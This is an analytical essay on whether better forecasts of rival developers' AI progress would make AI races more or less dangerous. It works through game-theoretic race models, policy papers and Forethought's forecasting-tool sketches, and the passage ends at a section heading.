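# Whether clearer forecasts of rivals' AI capabilities would intensify races

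## What a forecast of a rival's AI progress could reveal

Companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete while knowing rather little about one another. They see the products a rival releases and the research it publishes, and they guess at the rest. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *AI race* defines an AI race as a competition between teams to develop advanced AI first. People who worry about such races are also concerned that a competitor can go faster by spending less on safety. Better forecasts of a rival's progress would reduce the guessing, but it is not obvious whether competitors would then race harder or hold back.

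Suppose two developers, A and B, each believe that the first to finish a certain system will gain a great deal. A needs nine more months to build it and B needs eleven, and both plan to test the finished system for three months before using it. Neither knows the other's schedule. Then both receive the same accurate forecast that A is two months ahead. B can work out that if it skips the tests, it will finish in month 11, a month before A. A can work out the same thing, and can be sure of finishing first only by cutting its own testing to less than two months. Before the forecast, neither had a clear reason to cut testing. For all B knew, it was a year behind, and skipping the tests would have gained it nothing.

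If A had instead wrongly believed that B was two months ahead, it would already have had a reason to drop its tests to overtake a competitor that was in fact behind. An accurate forecast would then give A back nearly two months of testing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) formally models both possibilities. Knowing each other's capabilities could keep competitors from starting a dangerous race in the mistaken belief that they are losing, but it could also show them that they are close and lead them to cut corners for a small edge. In the model, the second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead almost decides the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier found public knowledge of capabilities dangerous in a model where any lead, however small, wins.

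*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. The forecast that leads A to drop its tests is an example, because it creates a risk even though nobody in the story lies or makes a mistake.

The same uncertainty appears in writing on policy. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers mostly about the United States and China, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work) or from the race itself. Better forecasts would directly address the problem if ambiguity is the main danger, but if the race is, they may only show rivals how close it is.

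### Forethought's forecasting tools

The question is becoming practical because AI systems may soon make such forecasts easy to obtain. *Design sketches*, which the research organisation Forethought published on 10 February 2026, describes three tools for "strategic awareness", meaning an accurate picture of one's situation and where it is heading. The most relevant here is "ambient superforecasting". A user would type a question about the future as if into a search engine and get back a probability as good as one from a superforecaster, a person with an unusually accurate record of predictions. The system would first turn the question into several precise ones. For each, it would look up how often similar things have happened, search for other relevant facts (perhaps including the user's private data) and produce a probability. It would then explain the results in terms that suit the user.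 Forethought's sample question is "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?", and a government could ask the same about a competitor.

Of the other two tools, one would run hundreds of simulated scenarios to show how a decision might play out. The other, which Forethought calls automated OSINT (open-source intelligence), would analyse public records to work out what an actor is really doing and why.

Forethought thinks a basic version of the forecasting tool is already within reach, since current systems are comparable to strong human forecasters. It also admits that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. These surely include how soon a rival will build something that nobody has built before.

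Forethought suggests that the tools it sketches could help people make fewer serious mistakes at a time when they have little idea what lies ahead. The tools could also have what it calls common knowledge effects: if many people have similar analyses, it becomes harder to manipulate a story or exploit knowing more than others do. But Forethought warns that users may trust the tools too much, that schemers may use them to plan better, and that if the best forecasts need a great deal of computing power, the richest actors will get them and could outmanoeuvre the rest. Its best guess is that the overall effect is positive, which it describes as a judgement call that people should revisit.

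The sketches do not mention racing in their main text. This omission matters because their expected benefits come from shared knowledge, which did harm in the case of A and B, where B's ignorance had been protecting A's tests.

Forethought's other pieces do discuss racing, but as a problem that better tools would ease. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that trusted forecasting systems could "align expectations between parties" and that automated negotiation could help companies and nations find alternatives to racing. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the companion to the February sketches, warns that without better coordination, competitive pressure will probably push developers to move as fast as possible. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, a survey of how AI could affect people's grasp of the truth, counts as harms the ways people might come to understand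 less, whereas A and B come to understand more.

Governments have their own reasons to want these forecasts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies improve how they collect and analyze intelligence on foreign AI development. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, urges governments to track AI progress in other countries. So someone will probably make such forecasts even if Forethought's tools are never built.

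### What the forecast is about

"A forecast of a rival's AI progress" can mean at least four things, and competitors have reason to react differently to each.

A forecast could reveal the capability gap, which is how far the leader is ahead of the next competitor. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), an essay against the whole idea of an AI race with China, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson give an example. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 four months later. But four months is only the gap between the releases, and companies also keep unreleased models in house. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of competition between AI firms, includes a lag between when a firm gains a capability and when its rival can observe it. The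 longer the lag, the bigger the lead a firm can build before the rival responds. A forecast that covers only released models could be quite accurate about them and still mislead both sides about where they stand.

OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and they redirected their efforts towards it. A forecast might have the same effect on a smaller scale. If A learns that B will probably succeed with a particular method, A also learns that the method probably works.

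A forecast can also estimate when someone will reach a given capability. Forethought's question about the UK concerns this kind of forecast, as does the call in *The Closing Window* for governments to detect when rivals are approaching dangerous thresholds. If A and B are two months apart today, that gap is a poor guide to who will build a dangerous system first when the system is fifteen years away, but a better one when it is six months away. Forecasting a timeline also requires deciding what counts as reaching a capability, which is difficult. According to *The Closing Window*, benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) often miss important capabilities, and it is hard to turn a score into a level of risk.

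Another factor is the stakes, or how much a competitor believes it would gain by winning and lose if a rival won. The example of A and B assumed that these were high. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, since fear of this could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. Some officials already reason that way. Arbel and Tokson quote the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well what an AI system pursues matches what people want from it.

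Arbel and Tokson themselves think the stakes are much lower. They argue that military AI has no finish line, that competitors soon copy whatever the leader does, and that customers switch between models according to cost and convenience. They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. They also concede that a lead could last if AI improved itself at an exponential rate, though they doubt that the growth would be exponential. A forecast that settled how much a lead is worth might do more than any measurement of the gap. If A were convinced that coming first was worth little, it would keep its three months of tests whatever B was doing.

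Lastly, a forecast could cover the rival's conduct or intentions, such as whether it is slowing down or will keep its word. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Pacing means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work allows. Under any such arrangement, A needs to know whether B has really slowed, and B's score on a public benchmark will not show that. Forethought's coordination sketches include a tool for this, in which two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor. The auditor goes through the confidential records of one, reports to both on questions they chose in advance, and then deletes the data. Forethought regards this as technically hard because the really useful versions may need very high reliability.

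### What makes a forecast clearer

The word "clearer" also covers several improvements, and they need not come together.

A forecast could reduce the error in A's estimate of its lead. Suppose A correctly guesses that it is two months ahead, but thinks anything from a ten-month lag to a fourteen-month lead is plausible. A better forecast narrows this range to a lead of one to three months, so A learns that it is neither far ahead nor far behind and that the race is close. If the true lead had been fourteen months, the same narrowing would have shown A that it could test for even longer than it had planned. The effect of reducing error therefore depends on the true gap, which nobody can know when deciding whether to build the forecasting tool.

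A clearer forecast could also reduce bias, meaning repeated errors in the same direction. Correcting a habit of overestimating rivals would remove a reason to hurry, while correcting a habit of underestimating them would add one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes AI research as having gone from very open to much more secretive over several years, so that anyone with only public information is likely to have a limited or flawed picture. We can therefore expect mistakes, but we can't tell from this whether they will be overestimates or underestimates. Rivals can also mislead forecasters deliberately. Forethought expects automated open-source analysis to create further incentives to reveal information selectively, and a company that wants to look stronger or weaker than it is would soon learn which sources the automated systems use.

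A forecast may seem clearer than it is. If a tool reports a gap of two months with great confidence when the real gap is ten, A will cut its tests unnecessarily because of a false belief.

The remaining improvement is to share the forecast more widely, without making it more accurate. Suppose A alone learns of the two-month gap. A knows that B could overtake it, but also that B has no reason to think so. If B learns of the gap too, B sees that it could overtake A. If each then learns that the other has been told, the gap becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A must now expect B to act on the forecast, and B must expect A to shorten its tests first.

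A forecast of rivals' conduct could easily make a race less intense. If A and B are both slowing down, and each knows this and knows that the other knows it, neither has to keep a secret project going as insurance. Such a forecast may therefore be useful because it is widely shared, even though wide sharing makes a forecast of the gap between rivals dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races with unknown information, in which competitors do not know even their own capability, with private information, in which each knows only its own, and with public information, in which each knows everyone's. In all three, competitors have the same access to information. If only A could afford a forecasting tool, A would know both capabilities and B would know only its own, which is the imbalance behind Forethought's worry about the richest actors.

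### Security dilemmas, attacks and pre-emption

So far A and B have only hurried. States have other options, and the vocabulary for them is easy to muddle.

A security dilemma is a situation in which one side's measures for its own safety make the other side less safe. Arbel and Tokson apply the idea to AI. Each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which responds by investing more, and each round is further evidence that they are racing. Arbel and Tokson also suggest that talk of a race may create one. They document only the American side, where officials and lobbyists invoke China when they argue for lighter regulation, and do not show that Beijing sped up in response. Still, the dilemma helps explain why a forecast of capabilities alone might do harm. It could show a country that its rival will have twice as much computing power next year without showing what the power is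 for.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to a belief that the rival is about to strike. *The War of Fog*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine and so not a strong authority, classes Israel's 1967 attack on its Arab neighbours as pre-emptive, because their forces stood ready, and Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor as preventive. A state considering a preventive attack wants to know how soon the rival will be stronger and how bad that would be. A state considering a pre-emptive attack wants to know what the rival intends to do in the next few days. Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both. Arbel and Tokson, for example, imagine a country that launches a "preemptive strike" because its rival is on the verge of a superweapon, but that attack is preventive unless the rival is about to use the weapon.

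Economists also use "pre-emption" for a firm moving first, or getting so far ahead, that a competitor no longer finds it worth trying. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites models by Harris and Vickers from the 1980s that study this alongside leapfrogging and the discouragement of laggards, in settings where firms observe and respond to each other's progress. Observation matters because a lead that B cannot see will not discourage it. An accurate forecast that put B fourteen months behind might persuade it to give up without A doing anything. If the forecast put B only two months behind, A could have a reason to speed up until the gap was wide enough to make B give up.

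## Models in which rivals choose once how much safety to give up

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of a story much like that of A and B. They concluded that a race becomes more dangerous the more competitors know about one another's capabilities and their own. Later papers on AI races often start from that result, but it holds only partly for forecasts of rivals' capabilities, for reasons the model makes clear.

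In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ. Each team then chooses, once, how much safety s to keep, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, which ranges from 0 (a rival's success is as good as the team's own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

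A team that drops all its precautions gains one unit of score. Full testing takes A and B three months, so for them one unit is three months, and A's two-month lead is two thirds of a unit. The number µ is the largest possible gap in ability between teams, measured in the same units. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats even the most able rival that keeps them all. If µ is 10, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

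Armstrong and colleagues find a Nash equilibrium for each of three cases: no information, private information and public information. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

### The three information cases

With no information, teams do not know even their own capability, so they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e to it. But its AI also becomes slightly more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, with probability 1/n. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams keep full safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

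With private information and two teams, a team of capability x wins with probability x/µ, which is also the probability that it bears the added risk from cutting safety. The gain from cutting safety is a little larger than before, because abler rivals keep more safety, which bunches their scores together and lets a small cut overtake more of them. Each team therefore chooses safety s = x/(1 + e), or full safety if x is above 1 + e. For n teams, the divisor is en − e + 1. Weaker teams take more risk, but the strongest team still wins, so a disaster becomes likely only when every team is weak.

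With public information, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader keeps safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, which makes overtaking worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is enmity. These are equal at s = Δ/e, where the laggard has no reason to overtake, so the leader keeps safety of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. In the case of A and B, with e = 1, A can keep two thirds of its safety, or two of its three months of tests. With e = 0.5, the formula gives more than 1, so A keeps all three months.

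To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

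When e = 1 and µ = 2, the more capable of two teams has an average capability of 4/3. With private information, it sets its safety at half its capability, or 2/3 on average, which leaves a risk of 33%. With public information, its safety equals its lead over the other team, up to a maximum of 1. The lead also averages 2/3, so the risk would be the same without that maximum. But any lead beyond 1 adds no safety, which lowers average safety to 7/12 and raises the risk to 42%.

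With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, no lead is larger than the leader needs to take full precautions. With public information, average safety is the average gap of 1/6 divided by 0.5, or 1/3. With private information, it is the winner's average capability of 1/3 divided by 1.5, or only 0.22. Public information is now safer, with a 67% risk of disaster against 78%. Halving enmity doubles the safety of a leader that can see how far ahead it is, if it was taking less than half its precautions. A team that can't see its rival's capability raises its safety by only a third, because the rival might be just ahead.

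Under the two rules, public information makes the winner safer when the laggard's capability is below 1/(1 + e) of the leader's, unless the leader is fully safe anyway. This threshold is half the leader's capability when e = 1 and two thirds when e = 0.5. Someone deciding whether to publish a forecast usually has some idea whether the race is close, so the threshold is more useful to them than the average over all possible races.

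At high µ, the risk is greater with public information than with private. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, it is 9.7% with public information and 1.3% with private. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a dangerous race under private information requires every team to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. Under public information it requires only that the top two teams be close in capability, and the probability of that falls much more slowly.

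### Learning about rivals and learning about oneself

Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that information increases danger depends heavily on the no-information case, which is never riskier than the other two. In that case teams don't know even their own capabilities, whereas an AI company knows its own unreleased models, staff and chip supply. A forecast of its rivals' capabilities moves it from something like private information towards public information. In the table, that step raises the risk in two rows, lowers it in two and leaves it unchanged in one. Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer than private information when µ and enmity are low, but their abstract omits this.

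"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) defends the no-information case in a footnote, arguing that AI developers know their resources but not how hard AI is or which routes lead there, so they effectively don't know their own capability. Companies surely have a better idea now of what they will gain from more computing power. But a company could know everything about its own models and still not know whether it is two years from a dangerous system or ten.

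Forecasts of timelines therefore work differently in the model from forecasts of rivals. A forecast of how far a company's present resources will take it gives the company some information about its own capability. That moves it from no information towards private information, a step that never lowers the risk in the model and, with e = 1 and µ = 2, raises it from zero to 33%. So a tool that forecasts only how hard AI is, and nothing about particular rivals, could still do more damage than one that reveals the gap between companies.

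### How enmity carries the stakes

The model represents the stakes as enmity (e), how much the teams mind losing. With two teams, µ = 1 and public information, raising e from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%, even though the teams' capabilities and their knowledge of them stay the same.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because the competitors are old rivals or because the technology could greatly harm whoever lacks it. They doubt that even bitter rivals would give up much safety in a race to build a next-generation fighter jet, since losing that race is only a little worse than winning it.

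The risk also depends on how bad a disaster would be, because Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a disaster at 0 and measure other outcomes relative to it. Suppose a government values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −3. Its enmity on their scale is 0.25, because losing is three quarters of the way up from disaster to victory. With µ = 1 and public information, the risk would be 23%. If the government thought a disaster was no worse than losing, its enmity would be 1 and the risk 67%. A convincing forecast of how bad a disaster would be could therefore make the race much safer, even if it included no information about who is ahead.

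*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint published without peer review, uses a similar idea in a newer model. Two states each choose once between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of experts. If both states think a catastrophe would be severe enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it would be much less severe, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, there are cases where each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and others where the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Unlike in the older model, a state can't give up just a little safety, but in both models a close race is more dangerous.

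Forecasts of the value of winning can also change enmity, e. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competitors may overestimate what they would gain by winning. An accurate forecast would lower e if they do, but raise it if they underestimate the gain.

More competitors usually make the race worse. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five raises the public-information risk from 12% to 27%, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability. With private information, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to give up safety. A forecast covering a crowded industry could therefore be much more dangerous than one covering two rivals. A newer model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, described by UChicago Harris, also studies how the number of firms affects safety. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard,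 and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), it shows that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

### When the stronger competitor can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep two competitors, capabilities between 0 and µ and the same payoffs, but a higher score only improves the odds of winning. If competitors A and B have scores kA and kB, A wins with probability exp(m × kA) / [exp(m × kA) + exp(m × kB)], where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. This formula is called a logistic contest function. When m is 0, each competitor has a 50% chance of winning. A competitor whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the older one.

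Suppose two competitors know that they are level and keep the same safety s. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cut also lowers its payoff by ε in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(me). With enmity 0.9, tied competitors keep 11% of full safety when m is 20, 37% when m is 6, and all of it once m falls to about 2.2. Under the older assumptions they would keep none at any positive enmity.

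Luck therefore protects safety in a close race, most of all when competitors know the race is close. Public information still leads rivals to cut fewer corners on safety if they turn out to be far apart, and more if they turn out to be close. The second effect shrinks quickly as m falls, because cutting corners then gains a competitor little. Competitors with private information change their behaviour more slowly. A weak one doesn't know that its rival is far ahead, so it keeps cutting corners, and with more luck in the race it sometimes wins.

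With µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, private information is riskier than public information when m is below 6, and less risky when m is above 6. Having no information is never riskier than having private information, for any m.

The crossover at m = 6 may not hold for other values of µ and enmity. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas describe the limit in which m is infinite, and for the values used here they give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases. The extra danger from public information therefore appears above m = 6 and has almost disappeared again when m is very large. This fits a note in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper that public-information risk declines mildly once m is above 20. With e = 1 and µ = 2, public information is still about eight percentage points riskier in the limit, and there is no reason to expect the same crossover.

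### An error in the published condition

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a condition for public information to be riskier than private as m becomes infinite. The printed condition, µ > [(e + 1)³ + e²] / (3e), does not match the older model's formulas, which should apply in that limit.

For two teams with µ of at least e + 1, the private-information risk is (e + 1)² / (3µ²), and the public-information risk simplifies to e(3µ − e) / (3µ²). Public information is riskier when e(3µ − e) > (e + 1)², or equivalently when µ > [(e + 1)² + e²] / (3e). The printed version has a cube where there should be a square. The same error is in the August 2023 manuscript by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so the journal's typesetters did not introduce it.

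Both the printed and corrected conditions apply only when µ is at least e + 1, because the private-information formula is different below that. At e = 1, the printed condition implies that public information is riskier only when µ is above 3. But in the table, the risk at e = 1 and µ = 2 is 42% with public information and 33% with private. The corrected threshold is 1.67, so at e = 1 public information is riskier wherever the condition applies.

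The printed condition therefore understates how often public information is the greater danger in a fully decisive race. This understatement doesn't seem to affect the crossover at m = 6, which comes from simulations, and the main argument about decisiveness still holds.

### Is frontier AI a decisive race?

Nobody has measured m for AI. In the model, if m is 6 and only one of two equally capable competitors drops all its precautions, that competitor wins with odds of about 400 to 1.

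Suppose A and B were level and only A skipped its three months of tests. If each company's finishing date were uncertain by about two months (one standard deviation), A would win roughly 86% of the time, which corresponds to an m of about 1.8. For m to reach 6, the finishing dates would have to be predictable to within about three weeks, and research projects seldom are. But the race becomes more decisive as good safety work takes longer. If full safety took a year of work instead of three months, dropping it would nearly always win, and m would be well above 6.

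Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when developers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology iterates on an existing one. Frontier AI involves both. Training a larger model by a known method is iteration, and a company with more chips can be fairly confident of the result. Finding a new method, as OpenAI did with o1, is closer to a search. DeepSeek soon responded with R1, which suggests that a small lead in one round does not guarantee a lead in the next.

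Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect decisiveness, m, to rise towards the end of a race, when the remaining steps are clearer. This is the most worrying part for forecasts, because frontier AI may have low or moderate decisiveness now and become highly decisive just as the most dangerous systems come within reach. A forecast of the gap between rivals that was harmless early on could then do harm, when it would also be more accurate and more sought after.

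Forecasting tools could even raise m themselves. A race is indecisive partly because competitors don't know which efforts will succeed. A tool that told them how much capability a given amount of computing power would produce would remove some of that uncertainty, and each competitor would be surer of gaining from cutting corners. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty leaves room for a pause. A tool that shows competitors the gap between them may therefore also create the conditions that make this information dangerous.

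In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that AI was not a highly decisive race. They note that the top AI companies regularly published results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which Armstrong and colleagues' model would not predict. This evidence is suggestive at best, because companies have since become more secretive and nobody knows how much they would have spent on safety without competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues also caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

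### What the models assume

Both models let competitors choose only once, so rivals can't respond when a company cuts its tests or reward one that holds back. This matters a lot for ties, which are the worst case in these models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms choose their speed at every date, tied firms pause if their capabilities are not too far above what safety work can handle.

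The models also treat capabilities as fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to raise its budget much. But a forecast can change capabilities, since a laggard may respond by copying the leader's method, spending far more or giving up. These responses would have opposing effects, so it is unclear whether leaving them out of the models makes forecasts look better or worse than they are.

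These models also assume that competitors know either nothing or everything about their rivals' capabilities. Real forecasts give partial information and can be wrong. With enmity 1, a leader that is truly 0.8 ahead would keep 80% of full safety. If both sides believed a forecast that put the gap at 0.1, the leader would keep only 10%, and the risk would rise from 20% to 90%. Overestimating the gap can be just as bad. If the true gap were 0.1 and both sides believed it was 0.8, the leader would keep 80% of its precautions, and a laggard that kept none would overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues mention fuzzy information as a possible refinement, but neither they nor Emery-Xu and colleagues model it.

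In the basic models, only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk rises when the loser's safety matters too, because each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. With no information, enmity of 0.9 and equal weight on winner and loser, competitors keep only 55% of the safety they would have kept if only the winner's mattered, unless that was already the maximum. The loser's safety matters for companies that test dangerous systems during the race, since a laggard's accident can hurt everyone long before the race ends.

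Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out agreements between rivals, which is its most important omission for anyone hoping that clearer forecasts would help rivals hold back. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one. Firms promise in advance that whoever wins will give a share of its winnings to good causes, and the promise takes effect only if every firm signs. Winning is then worth less compared with losing, which has the same effect as lowering enmity.

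Suppose that two firms with enmity 0.5 learn that the gap between them is 0.1. Without an agreement, the leader keeps a safety of 0.2 and its expected payoff is 0.2. Now suppose that both firms pledge to donate 89% of the winnings and regard the donations as half as bad as a disaster. The leader can then keep full safety, and its expected payoff rises to 0.56, while the laggard's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Both have good reason to sign because they know how close and dangerous the race is.

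More generally, Bova and colleagues find that firms are often more willing to join an agreement once they know each other's capabilities. The exception is when enmity is high, but firms then have strong reasons to join even without the information. Public information can therefore make a race more dangerous if nobody negotiates, but it can also make negotiation easier. Which effect prevails depends on whether firms can trust the promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner made very powerful by AI might be able to break it.

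In some cases in Roussel and colleagues' model, a forecast of the rival's conduct would help too. When each state would pause if it expected the other to, evidence that the rival is pausing may be enough to keep both from racing.

Competitors cannot attack each other in the models of Armstrong and colleagues or Emery-Xu and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state may attack a rival to prevent a shift in power, but set this aside to study accidents. In their model, a laggard that learns it is far behind has no option except to lose. If its enmity is close to 1, it regards losing as almost as bad as a disaster. A real government in that position might consider bombing the leader's data centres. News of a wide gap, which calms the race in the model, could then provoke an attack.

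## Models in which rivals watch each other over time

In the models discussed so far, competitors choose only once. Since the 1980s, economists have also studied races in which they can choose more than once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites the models by Harris and Vickers and a 1983 paper on patent races that Fudenberg wrote with three colleagues. In these models, a firm that sees itself falling behind may become discouraged.

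Suppose a patent is worth 100 and another year of research costs 10. If two firms are level, each has an even chance of winning the patent and good reason to continue. A firm that can see its chance has fallen to 5% should give up, and the leader can then slow down because nobody is chasing it.

Extra effort raises a competitor's chance of winning most when the race is close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model with a decisiveness of 6, enough extra effort to add 0.1 to a competitor's score raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65% if it is level with its rival, from 5% to 8% if it is half a unit behind, and from 95% to 97% if it is half a unit ahead. Rivals who can see that they are nearly level therefore have the most reason to increase their effort.

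A wide gap doesn't always make a race less intense, though. A laggard may carry on if one lucky discovery could take it past the leader, a possibility economists call leapfrogging. And in a race to build something dangerous, a laggard that lacks the resources to work harder can still skip precautions.

### When a laggard gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model that temptation. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge about a risky technology, and each can see the other's level. States move up a level by chance over time. In each period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states if its builder barely understands it. At the top level of knowledge the technology is perfectly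 safe, which gives states a reason to wait.

In a simplified version of the laggard's choice, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys at once, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing. If a disaster counts as −1, a win as 0 and a loss as −e, where e is enmity, then deploying is worth −0.2 − 0.5e on average and waiting is worth −e. Deploying is therefore better when enmity is above 0.4. If poorer technology cuts the laggard's chance of winning to 4% and the chance of disaster stays at 20%, deploying is better only when enmity is above 0.83.

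So the dangerous laggard is one that hates losing and has a real chance of winning. With such a laggard, Stafford and colleagues find that the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because a state that knows more can get the same performance with less risk. They compare this with runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level won't risk being caught cheating, and those far behind accept defeat, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tie was the worst case. In this model a moderate gap can be worse than a tie, and a forecast that reveals such a gap could lead the laggard to gamble.

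Forecasts of how dangerous the technology is can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can whenever its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above that, the laggard can be willing to hold back, and above about 20% the leader can be too. If both states believe the chance is 22% and then learn it is 15%, they stop waiting, and with the example's other values the overall risk of disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%.

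Stafford and colleagues also consider a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from one another. Two bitter enemies would take fewer risks if they had the same level of knowledge than if one lagged. But openness could also make a hopeless laggard capable of competing, and a state with a temporary lead might take risks to use it before it disappeared. This analysis is relevant to any forecast that reveals a rival's method along with its progress.

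### A pact that works only at some gaps

A laggard can also bargain with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs. In the paper's model, two states do research that brings everyday benefits, sometimes causes accidents that hurt both, and may eventually produce a transformative AI that gives its owner a lasting advantage. The states can make a pact in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

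Both sides can gain from a deal in which the leader shares its technology and the laggard stops its research. The leader is certain to arrive first, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's work would have caused. Whether they keep the deal depends on the gap between them. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At a gap of two discoveries, both keep the deal. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears the laggard enough.

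This narrow range appears when the stakes are high and the everyday benefits of AI are moderate. If those benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind either accepts a pact or drops out without one. If they are very large, no pact is possible at any gap. Lowering the stakes doesn't always help. When Stafford and Trager cut the yearly penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard becomes willing to stop whatever the gap, but the leader never has a reason to share.

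In this model, both states know the gap. If they had instead guessed that it was two and a better forecast showed it was three, the leader would have reason to abandon a pact that had been working. If they had guessed three and the forecast showed two, a pact could become possible. So a more accurate estimate of the gap could push the rivals toward racing or toward cooperating, even when both have the option to cooperate.

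The pact also requires the laggard to remain a threat. Stafford and Trager consider a version in which the leader pays money instead of sharing technology. The gap then widens, so the leader will eventually have no reason to pay. Expecting this, the laggard may refuse the deal at the start. A laggard thoroughly discouraged by a forecast is in the same weak position.

For some parameter values, the pact holds even if one side can't watch the other. If the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may still comply when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over discoveries on a fixed schedule. But after a run of bad luck the leader may have none left to hand over, and the pact collapses because the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

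Both papers are 2022 drafts marked as preliminary, and some of the results come from numerical searches over chosen values. The reasoning about who would break a deal, and at what size of gap, is more useful than the particular numbers.

### Stopping for good

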